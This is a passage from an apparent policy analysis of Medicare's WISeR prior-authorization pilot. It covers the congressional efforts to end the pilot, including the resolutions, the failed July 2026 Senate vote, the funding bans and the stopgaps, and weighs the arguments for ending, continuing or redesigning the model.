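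Treating every unsubmitted rule as void would also affect much more than WISeR. Peter Strauss, a law professor at Columbia, told Congress in 1997 that agencies take tens of thousands of actions each year that meet the Act's definition of a rule, and argued that submitting them all would swamp Congress and GAO. This does not excuse HHS, but it suggests why "illegally" is hard to apply here, since agencies often fail to submit this kind of document and usually keep using it.

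HHS could also correct the omission without redesigning the model, by submitting the notice. The notice would then take effect in the ordinary way, or after a further waiting period if the government classified it as a major rule. Murray was right that HHS had skipped a step the law requires, but she went beyond GAO's decision when she said GAO had confirmed that the whole program was illegal.

The Senate's refusal in July to take up the resolution does not settle the question in HHS's favor, and CMS cannot treat the vote as approval of WISeR. Section 801 of title 5 of the U.S. Code bars courts and agencies from inferring Congress's intent from its failure to enact a resolution of disapproval.

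Section 805 limits lawsuits based on the Congressional Review Act, but it would not by itself prevent a challenge on other grounds, such as that CMS should have invited public comment first. Senate Democrats asked CMS in September 2025 why it had not.

In March 2026, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued CMS under the Freedom of Information Act for information about the contractors' technology, according to the Medicare Policy Initiative. A Medscape article that a blog reposted as *Physicians, Lawsuit Challenge Medicare's WISeR Prior Auth Experiment* (Awesome Capital, 2026) covered both doctors' complaints and this case, and its headline could give the impression that doctors had sued. The article describes only the foundation's suit, which seeks records on matters including the contractors' payment agreements, their algorithms and how the systems were tested.

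## The resolutions, the Senate vote and the spending bills

When GAO issued its decision in May 2026, Democrats had been trying to stop WISeR for eight months. They had written to CMS and introduced repeal bills in both chambers, and a Republican-led House committee had voted to cut off the model's funding. Neither the bills nor the funding cutoff had become law. GAO's decision let Democrats force a Senate vote, which they lost in July. The dispute over funding has continued into December.

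### Letters and repeal bills in 2025

In September 2025, Wyden, Gillibrand and Blumenthal wrote to Mehmet Oz, who runs CMS, and to the director of the Innovation Center. Another 15 Senate Democrats signed the letter. They asked CMS to delay the model until it had studied the effects on access to care and had heard from patients, doctors and suppliers. They also asked why CMS had chosen the six states and how it planned to use AI. Eight months later, CMS had not answered, according to the Senate Finance Committee background paper.

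That same month, on September 11, Mark Pocan, a Wisconsin Democrat, introduced H. Res. 704, which would have declared the House's opposition to the model. Congress.wiki, a site that summarizes legislation, lists no further action on it. Such a resolution is not binding, so CMS could have ignored it even if it had passed.

The repeal bills would have had legal force. DelBene introduced H.R. 5940, the Seniors Deserve SMARTER (Streamlined Medical Approvals for Timely, Efficient Recovery) Care Act, on November 7, according to *Seniors Deserve SMARTER Care Act of 2025*, a page on the bill-tracking site PolicySoup. In *Democrats Introduce Legislation to Block Harmful Red Tape in Medicare*, DelBene's office named five other sponsors: Landsman, Pocan, Ami Bera of California, and Kim Schrier and Rick Larsen of Washington.

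Warren's office (2025) announced the Senate version, S. 3480, on December 15, with Murray, Wyden and Gillibrand as its main sponsors. The bill, as quoted by Gillibrand's office, would forbid the secretary of HHS to implement WISeR "or any substantially similar model". By May 2026, another 17 senators, all Democrats, had cosponsored the bill, and 22 organizations had endorsed it.

Neither bill could advance without Republican support. The House sent H.R. 5940 to the Ways and Means Committee and the Energy and Commerce Committee. The Senate sent S. 3480 to the Finance Committee, whose chairman, Crapo, later spoke against ending the model. Even if he had let the bill out of committee, it would have needed 60 votes to overcome a filibuster.

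### The resolutions of May 2026 and the request for data

Wyden introduced the first Senate resolution of disapproval, S. J. Res. 192, on May 19, five days after he had GAO's decision printed in the Congressional Record. The resolution's text lists 18 Democrats and one independent, Bernie Sanders, as cosponsors. They included all six Democratic senators from the states where the model operates: Murray and Maria Cantwell of Washington, Ruben Gallego and Mark Kelly of Arizona, and Cory Booker and Andy Kim of New Jersey.

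Landsman and DelBene introduced the House version on the same day. The body of the U.S. House of Representatives' *H. J. RES. 187* (2026) is a single sentence that disapproves the notice CMS published on July 1, 2025, and adds that "such rule shall have no force or effect". Because CMS had never submitted the notice to Congress, the sponsors also had to identify GAO's letter and the pages of the Congressional Record where it appeared. The resolution has no instructions for winding the model down, so CMS would have had to decide what to do about requests still under review.

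The Congressional Review Act gives senators a short period in which they can force a vote. The sponsors said in *Landsman, DelBene Lead Fight to Overturn AI Model Delaying and Denying Care*, from Landsman's office, that Congress had this power, but in the House the majority's leaders decide which measures reach the floor. Members can get around them with a discharge petition, but that takes signatures from a majority of the House, normally 218. Democrats would have needed several Republicans to sign.

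In June, Democrats also pressed CMS for more data on the model, which they feared was delaying care, as Olsen (2026) reported in *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*. The reviews had been running for five months by then, and most of the public evidence about delays came from hospitals, doctors and patients rather than from CMS, which held the records.

Olsen's report appeared on June 24, the day Wyden introduced another resolution, S. J. Res. 198, with the same title as the first. It is unclear why he needed a second one. PolicySoup's *Disapprove CMS WISeR Prior Authorization Rule* shows that the new resolution then went onto the Senate's calendar of business ready for the floor. A petition by 30 senators, which the Act allows, probably put it there, since the Republican majority had little reason to advance it.

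### The Senate vote of July 16

On July 16 Wyden moved that the Senate take up S. J. Res. 198. Only Wyden, Crapo and Murray spoke in the short debate just before the vote. Wyden said he hoped for a bipartisan result.

The motion failed 46 to 50. The U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 119th Congress* (2026) lists 44 Democrats and two independents, Sanders and Angus King of Maine, in favor. All 50 senators who voted against it were Republicans, including Susan Collins of Maine and Lisa Murkowski of Alaska, who sometimes break with their party.

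Four senators were absent: the Republicans Bill Hagerty, Mitch McConnell and Roger Wicker, and the Democrat Chris Murphy. According to the Congressional Record, Hagerty and Wicker would have voted no, so with all four present the motion would still have lost 48 to 52 even if Murphy and McConnell had both voted yes. To win among the senators present, the sponsors needed three Republicans to switch sides.

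The 12 senators from the six affected states split evenly. All six from Arizona, New Jersey and Washington voted to take up the resolution, and all six from Ohio, Oklahoma and Texas voted against:

| State | Senators | Vote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arizona | Gallego, Kelly | Yes |
| New Jersey | Booker, Kim | Yes |
| Washington | Cantwell, Murray | Yes |
| Ohio | Husted, Moreno | No |
| Oklahoma | Armstrong, Lankford | No |
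| Texas | Cornyn, Cruz | No |

The first three states have only Democratic senators and the other three only Republicans, so all of these votes followed party lines. Any complaints the Republicans may have heard about WISeR from doctors or patients in their states did not change a vote.

The sponsors may not have expected to win. When Wyden introduced the first resolution in May, he said in a Senate Finance Committee press release that forcing a vote would "show the American people that Democrats are on the side of seniors". He added that Republicans wanted to bring the insurance industry's worst abuses into traditional Medicare. With elections due in November, a recorded vote was useful to Democrats even if the resolution failed. But Republicans who disliked the model could not vote to overturn it without giving Democrats a victory.

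Winning the vote would not have ended the model that day, because the resolution itself still had to pass the Senate and the House and get past President Trump.

### The House committee's ban on funding

A ban on spending money to run WISeR drew more Republican support. Congress funds most federal agencies through 12 annual spending bills and can restrict how agencies use the money. A funding ban would leave the WISeR notice in place, but CMS could not legally use money covered by the ban to run the model.

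On September 9, 2025, Representative Lois Frankel, a Florida Democrat, proposed the first ban, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *House panel advances bill that would block funding for traditional Medicare prior*. The House Appropriations Committee, which was then working on the health department's fiscal 2026 spending bill, adopted her amendment unanimously. Robert Aderholt, the Alabama Republican who chairs the subcommittee responsible for the bill, spoke in support of the amendment, according to a letter to congressional leaders published by DelBene's office (2026).

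Doctors' organizations welcomed the amendment but did not assume it would become law. In a November 2025 statement published by the American Association of Neurological Surgeons (AANS, 2025), they asked the committee to help ensure that "any adoption of WISeR" would be thoughtful and cause little disruption. They also thanked the committee for recognizing that CMS had left doctors' groups out of the model's design.

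Their caution was justified, because a committee's bill is an early version and House and Senate leaders negotiate the final text with each other and the White House. On January 14, 2026, two weeks after WISeR began, 72 House Democrats led by Frankel and DelBene asked the leaders of both parties to keep the ban in the year's final agreement, but they did not succeed. In May, the Becker's Hospital Review article *Democrats ramp up efforts to repeal Medicare prior authorization pilot* listed spending amendments among the Democrats' unsuccessful attempts to block the model.

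#### The wording for fiscal year 2027

DelBene had already started on the next year's bill. On March 27, she and 34 other House Democrats sent proposed wording to Aderholt and to Rosa DeLauro of Connecticut, the senior Democrat on the committee, in a letter that DelBene's office (2026) published. The committee used most of the wording. Section 252 of the bill, H.R. 9260 (U.S. Congress), bars the use of money "made available in this Act or any other Act" to implement WISeR or "any such model that implements prior authorizations in traditional Medicare".

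The committee left out a phrase from DelBene's draft that would have explicitly extended the ban to money from "prior Acts and laws other than appropriations Acts". The omission could matter because the Innovation Center's main funding comes from the Affordable Care Act, not from the annual spending bills. The phrase "any other Act" probably covers that money too, but DelBene's version would have made it harder for CMS to argue otherwise.

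Section 252 is broader in one respect than a resolution of disapproval, which would bar only new rules that were "substantially the same" as WISeR. The section would apply to any similar model with prior authorization in traditional Medicare, apparently even one that didn't use AI and had the claims administrators do the reviews.

But the ban would probably expire with the annual spending law, as such conditions normally do unless Congress makes clear that they continue. Section 240 of the same bill, an unrelated ban, covers money made available "herein or hereafter". Section 252 has no such wording, so opponents would probably have to renew the ban every year until the model's planned end in 2031.

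#### The committee vote in June 2026

The committee adopted the ban on June 9, as Olsen (2026) reported in *House committee takes step toward blocking Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*. Fierce Healthcare's *House Appropriations Committee takes aim at CMS' WISeR pilot* described the vote as unanimous, while Becker's Payer Issues' *House committee votes to block funding for WISeR prior authorization pilot* called it a voice vote. Both descriptions can be right, because in a voice vote members call out their answers together and nobody records how each member voted.

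The unanimous vote is weaker evidence of Republican opposition to WISeR than it might seem. Hanson linked the ban to a manager's amendment from Aderholt. Such amendments usually combine many changes to a bill, so some members may have accepted the package without much interest in the ban. Aderholt's own position is clearer, since he had backed a ban two years in a row.

The committee also wrote that it was concerned WISeR would burden patients and providers and delay care. According to Fierce Healthcare, the committee urged CMS to describe the model's effects in its fiscal year 2028 budget request and to explain how it chose the states. Senate Democrats had asked about the choice of states the previous September.

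The committee then approved the spending bill by 34 votes to 28, according to AHLA's *House Appropriations Panel Passes HHS FY 2027 Funding Measure Blocking Medicare AI* (2026). That margin suggests most Democrats voted against the bill even though it contained the ban they had asked for. They had reasons to oppose other parts of the bill, which would have cut the health department's discretionary funding by about 4 percent, to $110.8 billion, and restricted spending on abortion information and research into gun injuries.

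House and Senate Republicans acted differently on WISeR within six weeks. The circumstances of the two votes may explain this better than any disagreement between the chambers. In the House committee, a Republican offered the ban as part of a Republican bill, and members did not have to record their votes on it. In the Senate, Democrats forced a recorded vote on a resolution that would only have canceled a Trump administration program.

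### How the stopgap law left WISeR running

Aderholt reported H.R. 9260 to the full House on June 11 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). At the end of June, The National Law Review's *Is the WISeR Prior Authorization Pilot Dead or Alive?* (2026) noted that both chambers still had to pass the bill and that similar provisions had failed before. Hanson reported that the bill then stalled.

On July 17, the day after the Senate vote on WISeR, House Republican leaders released a stopgap bill that would fund the government through December 4 and put off the final spending decisions (EY, 2026). The House passed it (CBS News, *House passes short-term bill to punt government funding fight past midterm elections*), but Congress eventually settled on a later date. On September 1 the House approved a stopgap that lasts through December 11 (ABC News, *House passes funding bill, avoiding shutdown ahead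 of midterm elections*, 2026). Kalra (2026) reported in *Congress Punts Government Funding Fight Until After the Midterms* that a broader package would probably depend on the election results.

A stopgap, formally a continuing resolution, funds agencies at existing levels and generally under the previous year's conditions. Those conditions did not include a ban on WISeR because the 2025 attempt had failed. Congress could have added a ban to the stopgap but did not, so the model kept running without Congress separately deciding to keep it.

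### What opponents can still try

The stopgap expires on December 11, and Congress is likely to pass another. Trapnell (2026) reported on November 30 in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* that neither chamber had finished the annual bills. Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota, a Republican on the Appropriations Committee, said he had heard no talk of finishing them now, only of a stopgap until February or March. The administration has reportedly suggested March 31, while some Democrats prefer a date in February.

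Opponents could try to attach the WISeR ban to this stopgap. Rounds said it might include "anomalies", meaning exceptions to the usual practice of continuing existing funding. The White House has sent Congress a list of requests, including more money for defense and fighting wildfires. But Republicans control both chambers until January 3, so their leaders would have to agree to the ban. If Congress misses the deadline, the shutdown would probably not stop WISeR, since Medicare's payments and most of the Innovation Center's money do not depend on the annual spending bills.

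Democrats take control of both chambers on January 3, 2027. The repeal bills, the resolutions and H.R. 9260 all expire with the old Congress, so members who want to revive them will have to introduce them again. The main legislative routes differ in what they would do and how many votes they would need:

| Route | Effect on WISeR | Effect on similar models | Votes normally needed in the Senate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
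| Repeal bill | Forbids HHS to implement it | Forbids any "substantially similar" model | 60 to overcome a filibuster |
| Resolution of disapproval | Cancels the notice as if it had never taken effect | Forbids a rule that is "substantially the same" unless Congress authorizes it | A simple majority, if the special procedure applies |
| Funding ban, as in section 252 | Stops spending on it, probably for one year at a time | Stops spending on similar models with prior authorization in traditional Medicare | 60 to overcome a filibuster of the spending bill |

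President Trump could veto any of these measures. Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, or 67 senators if all vote. The July motion won 46 votes. A Democratic majority could bring a repeal bill to the floor much more easily than before, but it would still need many Republican votes to override a veto.

The funding ban looks more likely to succeed. If the next stopgap lasts until February or March, the new Congress will write the final spending law for fiscal year 2027. DeLauro and Murray, the senior Democrats on the two appropriations committees, would normally chair them, and Murray was a main sponsor of the Senate repeal bill. To protect WISeR, Trump would have to veto a bill that funds much of the government. But Democrats would still need some Republican votes in the Senate, and they might give up the ban in negotiations for something they wanted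 more.

A new resolution of disapproval looks harder because the 60 session days that began on May 14 have probably run out. The Congressional Review Act gives Congress a fresh period in the next session for rules it received within the last 60 Senate session days or 60 House legislative days before adjourning. May 14 is probably too early to qualify, although the exact cutoff depends on how many days the chambers meet in December.

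Congress might also get a new period to review the original notice if CMS formally submitted it. The same could happen if CMS issued another notice, for example to add services or states, and either CMS submitted that notice or GAO found that it was a rule. Even then, Trump could veto a new resolution.

From January, Democratic committee chairs can investigate WISeR without the president's agreement. They can hold hearings, call CMS officials and the contractors to testify, and subpoena data that CMS does not release voluntarily.

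## The case for ending WISeR

Supporters of repeal often cite patients who waited weeks in pain, but several of their main arguments would apply even if the WISeR contractors answered every request on time. They argue that people chose traditional Medicare partly because it rarely requires prior authorization, and that CMS changed those terms without a vote in Congress. They also fear that the model will make a public program work more like private insurance.

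### Who supports repeal

Some groups that represent patients and doctors support the Democratic repeal effort. The Alliance for Retired Americans, in *Opposing AI in Medicare Decisions* (2026), said it "categorically opposes" the model and would work to repeal it. The group endorsed DelBene and Murray's repeal bill, as well as Landsman's Ban AI Denials in Medicare Act, H.R. 6361, which would bar HHS from testing or using AI models that delay or deny care in traditional Medicare. The podiatrists' national association, APMA (2025), endorsed the House and Senate versions of the repeal bill.

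The American College of Physicians (2025) backed Landsman's bill and urged Congress to stop WISeR. It had sounded more open to the idea in a July 2025 letter to CMS about the model, which said it supported reducing wasteful spending "through methods such as prior authorization", especially if evidence and respect for doctors' judgment guided the process.

Some critics have asked for less than repeal. The American Hospital Association wanted CMS to delay the model by at least six months and pay the contractors a flat fee, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AHA pushes CMS to delay Medicare prior authorization pilot*. ASE (2025), a society of heart-imaging specialists, reported that the doctors' groups that welcomed the House committee's first funding ban also proposed a delay until at least January 2027, a new way of paying the contractors, and exemptions for doctors who follow the rules.

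A few Republicans have helped. Olsen reported that Frankel said she had worked on the June 2026 funding ban with Andy Harris, a Maryland Republican, and that Aderholt called the measure bipartisan. But their support was for the funding ban, and no Republican senator voted to take up the resolution in July.

### What people chose

In making the argument from choice, Wyden told the Senate that seniors had paid into Medicare from every paycheck and expected an "ironclad guarantee" of affordable care in return, according to the Congressional Record. They could then choose between traditional Medicare and Medicare Advantage, which differed partly in how often they required approval for treatment.

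Cantwell (2026) made the argument most fully in *Floor Speech on WISeR Model*, shortly after the Senate vote. She said that people choose traditional Medicare because they want their doctors to make the decisions, and that anyone who prefers a different arrangement can choose Medicare Advantage. On this view, CMS does not need to bring prior authorization into traditional Medicare, because people willing to accept it can already join Medicare Advantage. If traditional Medicare requires it too, people who want to avoid it have no other program to join.

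Howie (2026) noted in *Washington seniors face denied, delayed care under AI Medicare review program* that Medicare Advantage has lower premiums but limits patients' choice of doctors and requires prior authorization. Some patients may have paid more for traditional Medicare partly to avoid these restrictions, and WISeR gives them less for their money.

Someone can accept this argument without thinking prior authorization is bad in itself. Murray and Cantwell have both cosponsored a bipartisan bill to streamline it in Medicare Advantage, according to Senator Patty Murray's office. DelBene and her House colleagues went further in their March letter, published by her office, and called prior authorization "bad for patients and providers", an objection that would also apply to Medicare Advantage.

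Cantwell overstated the argument when she said that 28 million Americans had chosen traditional Medicare because they wanted their doctors to decide. Many probably also wanted a wider choice of doctors. The Senate Finance Committee's background paper makes the safer claim that traditional Medicare's rare use of prior authorization is "often one of the reasons" people choose it.

The coverage rules already applied before 2026, even if reviewers seldom enforced them. Patients have lost the freedom to get these treatments without an outside review, but they never had a right to treatment outside the rules.

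So far WISeR affects a small part of traditional Medicare. By Cantwell's figures, about 18,600 people in Washington received the services in 2024 that are now under review, less than 3 percent of the state's traditional Medicare enrollment. She also warned that 1.1 million people could face delays or denials, but that figure is national and would apply only if WISeR reached every state.

### Doctors and patients cannot opt out

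Doctors in the six states must choose between prior authorization and pre-payment review, so GAO rejected HHS's description of the model as voluntary. Doctors are not paid extra for the work, as surgeons' groups complained in AANS's *Neurosurgery Joins Surgical Coalition in Opposition to CMS WISeR Model*. Jeb Shepard, policy director of the Washington State Medical Association, told Howie that doctors' groups had already hired full-time staff just to handle prior authorization for private insurers.

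Patients have even less control, since the doctor normally decides whether to request prior authorization. Patients could switch to Medicare Advantage, but they would probably face more prior authorization there. Yaver wrote that some were planning to get care in another state to avoid the reviews, which is hardly an option for someone who is frail or short of money.

Wyden called WISeR an "ill-advised experiment" that seniors had not asked for. The word "experiment" matters because the people who bear the risks did not agree to take part. CMS has a practical reason for making the reviews compulsory, since the doctors who provide the most doubtful care would be the least likely to volunteer. But who authorized a test matters more when it can work only by compelling people to join.

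### Whether Congress should have decided first

When the Democrats introduced their first resolution, Cantwell said that CMS should never have started WISeR "without congressional oversight". GAO's decision supports only part of this complaint, since CMS had to send Congress the notice but did not need its approval.

The Regulatory Relief Coalition, in *Opposition to Implementation of the WISeR Model in Medicare Fee-for-Service* (2025), questioned whether CMS had the authority to start the model. Twelve national organizations, most of them representing doctors, signed the letter to CMS. They argued that Medicare law gives no general permission for prior authorization in the traditional program. When Congress wanted prior authorization, as for some medical equipment, it passed a specific provision.

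The coalition relied on two other parts of the law. One requires CMS to issue a regulation if it changes a "substantive legal standard" for benefits or payment. The other sets up a voluntary procedure for doctors to ask in advance whether Medicare will cover a service. The patient has to consent to the request, and if the doctor never makes one, Medicare may not hold that against her in a later appeal. Under WISeR, by contrast, a doctor who does not ask in advance faces a special review of her claim.

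CMS can answer that WISeR does not change the coverage and payment standards, and that the agency may waive other provisions to test a model. The coalition did not discuss the waiver power, so its legal argument is incomplete.

The political argument is stronger. CMS started WISeR with a notice instead of a new law, so supporters didn't need a majority in both chambers, but opponents now have to find the votes to end it, probably enough to override a veto.

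Congress created this imbalance when it gave the Innovation Center the power to run such tests, so the same objection applies to the center's other mandatory models, including any that Democrats like. The resolutions would cancel WISeR but leave the center's general power in place.

### Privatization and the fear of expansion

In *RFK Jr.'s AI Pilot Program is a Trojan Horse for privatizing Medicare*, DelBene (2026) argued that WISeR could change traditional Medicare without Congress voting to privatize it. Private companies would limit care with the same method that Medicare Advantage insurers use, so the two programs would differ less. If CMS added more services and states, traditional Medicare could come to work much like a private plan.

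Like other critics, DelBene pointed to the timing of the announcement, which came four days after Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said that "Americans shouldn't have to negotiate with their insurer to get the care they need".

Other Democrats have made similar arguments. In a September 2025 letter to CMS, senators accused the agency of "importing the most unpopular elements of Medicare Advantage", according to the Senate Finance Committee (2025). Another group of lawmakers objected to giving for-profit companies "a veto over care" and asked CMS to target waste and fraud in Medicare Advantage instead, as Health Care Uncovered's *Lawmakers Sound the Alarm Against CMS's WISeR Model* reported.

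"Privatizing" is a strong word for what has happened so far. The government still writes the coverage rules and pays for the care, and the claims administrators that handled these services before 2026 are private insurers too. The argument is more convincing as a warning about where the model could lead, because WISeR gives private reviewers more decisions to make and a share of the money Medicare does not spend.

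The warning is more serious if the model spreads. Cantwell said the administration had "made it clear" that it expects to expand WISeR nationwide, but CMS's published plans are less definite, especially about new states. Doctors outside the model still have reason to pay attention. In *Lawmakers Seek to Halt Medicare's AI-Assisted Prior Authorization Model*, the nuclear cardiologists' society ASNC said it was concerned that CMS could add advanced imaging in future years. Shepard told Howie that the reviews had caused significant problems even with a narrow list of services, and that a much longer list could be "massively disruptive".

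### What would remain if the reviews worked well

Supporters of repeal also say that WISeR delays needed care and causes some patients to go without it, that the contractors' pay rewards denials, and that software is replacing doctors' judgment. They rely partly on experience with other insurers. In a survey that the Regulatory Relief Coalition cited months before WISeR began, 82 percent of doctors said prior authorization often or always delayed necessary care, and 32 percent said patients often abandoned treatment.

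If the contractors instead met every deadline, approved all care that satisfied the rules, had a qualified doctor make each refusal and received a flat fee, these practical objections would no longer apply. The arguments about choice and compulsion would remain but be weaker, since a short form and a quick approval are a small burden. The complaint about Congress would be just as strong, because it concerns how CMS started the model. The fear of expansion might even grow, since good results would give CMS a reason to extend the reviews.

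The objection to the contractors' pay would hold unless CMS changed how it pays them, even if nobody could show that the pay had caused a wrongful denial. The Regulatory Relief Coalition noted that Medicare law already bars one group of appeals contractors from receiving pay that depends on their decisions.

Cantwell has tried to fix the model as well as end it. After an April hearing, she wrote to Kennedy with a list of changes she wanted if the reviews had to continue, according to Medical Economics' *Medicare WISeR prior authorizations needed Congress' prior authorization, lawmakers say* (2026). They included:

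- answers within 72 hours, or 24 hours for urgent requests
- a written explanation of each denial by a human reviewer
- public figures on denials and on the contractors' gains
- a written analysis for Congress before any expansion

These changes would meet many of the practical complaints, and the last would give Congress some warning before the model spread. None would let a doctor or patient opt out. Organizations that asked only for a delay and flat fees could presumably accept a model with these changes. The Alliance for Retired Americans probably could not accept it, since it values being able to see specialists and visit hospitals "without Medicare's permission".

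### Changing prices instead of reviewing patients

Crapo replied in the July debate that ending WISeR early would deprive CMS of "a useful tool" against waste, fraud and abuse. After repeal, claims administrators could still examine records before paying, and auditors could still recover improper payments. But Medicare already had those tools while the spending that worries Crapo was growing.

Wyden's alternative was to change what Medicare pays. His example was skin substitutes, the wound coverings whose soaring cost Crapo had cited to defend the model. Wyden said CMS had since lowered its payment rates and closed the loophole behind the increase. When Medicare pays far more for a product than a doctor spends to buy it, the doctor profits from each use, so a lower payment rate removes much of the incentive to overuse it. With this approach, patients who need the product don't have to wait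 while a company reviews their records.

Cutting the price works well where overpayment causes the overuse. It works less well for a service that helps only some patients, such as a steroid injection in the spine. Medicare would pay the same reduced price whether or not the injection suited the patient, and some doctors might stop offering it altogether. Yaver, who accepts that overuse is a real problem, asks whether to treat it "with a hammer or with a scalpel" and considers WISeR the hammer. But a price cut can also be blunt, and a review of each patient's records is at least designed to distinguish the patients a service would help from those it wouldn't.

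Wyden also argued that skin substitutes were a poor justification for WISeR because they made up less than 1 percent of the services under review in Washington. But WISeR does not review skin substitutes in that state, so the figure is of little use for judging the four states where it does. He proposed no price changes for the other 12 services during the debate, and the resolutions include none. If Congress canceled WISeR, Medicare would go back to paying for most of that care without checking the records first, at least until CMS or Congress decided which prices to change.

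## The case for continuing WISeR, as designed or with changes

WISeR's defenders say the model is meant to solve the problem of Medicare paying without checking the records. Senator Crapo, CMS and its administrator, Mehmet Oz, have made much of the public case for keeping it. Some hospital and doctors' groups would accept a test like this one if CMS redesigned it.

### Why defenders want checks before treatment

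Crapo told the Senate in July that paying by volume contributes to "massive waste and abuse", according to the Congressional Record. A doctor who gives ten injections earns more than one who gives five, even if the extra five do no good, so Medicare's costs can rise without any dishonesty.

Defenders also argue that unneeded care hurts patients. When CMS announced the model, Oz said it would protect them from "unnecessary and often costly procedures", and Abe Sutton, who directs the Innovation Center, said low-value services can cause physical harm. In its formal notice, CMS cited an estimate that treatment by providers who were later prosecuted for fraud or abuse contributed to as many as 6,700 premature deaths in traditional Medicare. Those providers are an extreme group, so the estimate is a poor guide to what happens when an ordinary doctor gives too many injections, but it does support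 the argument that the old system also put patients at risk.

Several services on the list have a record of overuse. The Lown Institute's *Overuse costs Medicare billions. Will WISeR be the fix we need?*, an article from a research group that studies low-value care, counted about 98,000 vertebroplasties (injections of cement into a fractured bone in the spine) at US hospitals from 2020 to 2023 that met its criteria for overuse. The article also cites a 2021 finding by the health department's inspector general that 40 percent of nerve stimulator implants did not comply with Medicare's requirements, at a cost of more than $600 million. But some of those patients may have needed the implant and only lacked complete records. Knee arthroscopy, one of the three examples CMS gave when it announced the model, looks like a smaller problem, since only about 3,400 operations met the overuse criteria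 in four years.

Prior authorization can stop an unnecessary operation before it happens, whereas an auditor can only demand the money back afterwards, when the provider may no longer have it. The advantage is smaller for cheap services. The inspector general found 80,000 sessions of steroid injections that exceeded Medicare's limits, but they cost Medicare $13 million, or roughly $160 each. The staff time that providers and reviewers spend on each request could cost much of that amount.

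CMS also has a precedent in its prior authorization requirement for repeated nonemergency ambulance rides. An evaluation of that program found no harm to patients' care, judging by emergency visits, hospitalizations and deaths. The comparison with WISeR is imperfect because claims administrators ran those reviews without receiving a share of the savings, and the denials were for rides rather than treatments.

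### Unchanged rules and more certain payment

Defenders stress that the coverage rules have not changed and that patients can still see the doctors they choose.

Unchanged rules protect patients only if the contractors apply them as written. CMS's guide for providers said that records must support the need for a service with documentation "such as" the items listed. In a letter to Sutton just before the reviews began, the Surgical Coalition (2025), a group of surgeons' organizations, raised the concern that "such as" would let a contractor depart from the list. In its May 2026 guide for contractors, CMS tells them to apply the documentation requirements uniformly, which answers part of the concern.

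Crapo argued that the reviews can also help doctors. He said well-meaning clinicians face "opaque coverage guidelines" and may find out only after the work is done that Medicare will not pay. Advance approval makes payment more predictable. It could also be fast, since CMS's market research found that some Medicare Advantage plans approved requests almost instantly when the coverage criteria were very clear.

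That is a real benefit for an expensive implant. For most other services the benefit is probably small, because Medicare seldom examined the records before 2026 and most doctors could already expect to be paid. Surgeons who operate in hospitals may even have less certainty than before, because only the hospital's claim is reviewed and Medicare pays the surgeon only if that claim is approved. The Surgical Coalition pointed out that a surgeon could go unpaid because the hospital sent its paperwork late, and asked CMS whether it would hold the surgeon's claim in the meantime or pay it and take the money back.

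### Where the 25 percent estimate comes from

CMS opened its notice with the estimate that about 25 percent of US health spending is wasteful, meaning that cutting it would not make care or patients' health worse. It cited Shrank, Rogstad and Parekh (JAMA, 2019) and Speer and colleagues (American Journal of Public Health, 2020). The JAMA study counted high prices and administrative costs as waste, along with unneeded treatment. Checking a patient's records does not lower prices, and it adds to administrative costs.

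The services on the WISeR list could account for only a small part of Medicare's waste. Medicare spent about $1 trillion in 2023, so if it wasted money at the national rate, the waste would be about $250 billion a year. CMS cites an estimate from Congress's Medicare advisers of up to $5.8 billion for 31 low-value services, which is a little over 2 percent of that amount, and WISeR reviews only 13 services.

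Skin substitutes are a bigger target. Crapo said that Medicare's spending on them grew from $256 million in 2019 to $10 billion in 2024. But even if all $10 billion had been wasted, it would be 4 percent of the $250 billion. That spending was also national, while WISeR reviews skin substitutes in four states, and CMS has since cut what it pays for them. The 25 percent estimate is a good reason to worry about waste in general, but it does not help much in predicting what this model could save.

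Crapo's figures for skin substitutes are stronger evidence that Medicare needs better controls. He argued that technology could have caught the growth early, but he also said it "doesn't even take a technological machine" to see that something was wrong, which somewhat weakens the case for WISeR in particular. CMS could see the growth in its own billing totals and could have targeted the heaviest billers without asking every doctor for records.

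The Lown Institute considered that kind of targeted enforcement. Some hospitals in its data had rates of unnecessary vertebroplasty four times the national average, and at one of the worst, a single physician performed 71 percent of the procedures. But it concluded that overuse is too widespread to blame on a few bad doctors, and that Medicare could both review everyone and pursue the worst offenders.

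### What a test can teach

A trial in a few states is a reasonable way to find out whether the reviews would do more good than harm. Health economists made this argument in The Conversation's *Medicare is Experimenting With Having AI Review Claims* (2026). They described pilots as a key way for Medicare to improve, and thought this one could save money if CMS monitored it closely. They also saw an advantage over Medicare Advantage, because WISeR's contractors receive a fixed percentage of the savings and Medicare therefore cannot pay them more than it saves.

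The timing of the July vote supports Crapo's complaint that the resolution would end the pilot "prematurely". Doctors have 120 days to resubmit a refused request, so CMS could not know until July 28 how many refusals from the first three months would stand. The Senate voted on July 16. If the resolution had become law that month, CMS would have ended the test before it had complete results for one quarter.

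The model may save less in other states, though. CMS chose the six test states partly because Medicare had spent the most there on the listed services, which also makes an effect easier to detect. The economists also warned CMS to be especially careful about adding services for which unnecessary care is less common, since reviews would find less waste and could interrupt more needed care.

### The groups that would redesign the model

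The American Hospital Association's October 2025 letter, *AHA Comments on CMS WISeR Model*, states the middle position most clearly. It says WISeR could be "a useful tool" for keeping care in line with the evidence. It asks CMS to delay the model, pay contractors a flat fee, run a trial period without denials, and let patients appeal a refusal before treatment, as people in Medicare Advantage can.

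The association also asked CMS to:

- record how long clinicians spend on each denial that the software proposes, and how often they overrule it
- publish quarterly figures on approvals, denials and appeals
- require the contractors to use the data standard that private insurers had promised to adopt, so that hospitals could send requests from their own record systems
- add no states or services until the model had ended and CMS had evaluated it

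The American Medical Association, which represents doctors, was more critical in its July 2025 letter. According to the AMA's *National Advocacy Update* (2025), the group said the model risked delaying care and harming patients, and that CMS had not met legal requirements to invite public comment. It asked CMS to pause the January start, make participation voluntary, change the contractors' incentives, protect patients' data and publish clear instructions.

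The American College of Physicians (2025) was open to some prior authorization but opposed WISeR "in its current form." It wanted the model postponed and participation made voluntary. The Federation of American Hospitals (FAH), which represents for-profit hospitals, preferred no model at all. If CMS went ahead, FAH (2025) wanted public comment first and at least six months between the final instructions and the model's start.

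Making participation voluntary would change the test more than the other proposals would, because CMS would learn mostly about doctors who already followed the rules. A flat fee would avoid that problem. Medicare would pay the contractors even if they saved nothing, but CMS could still compare the six states with others.

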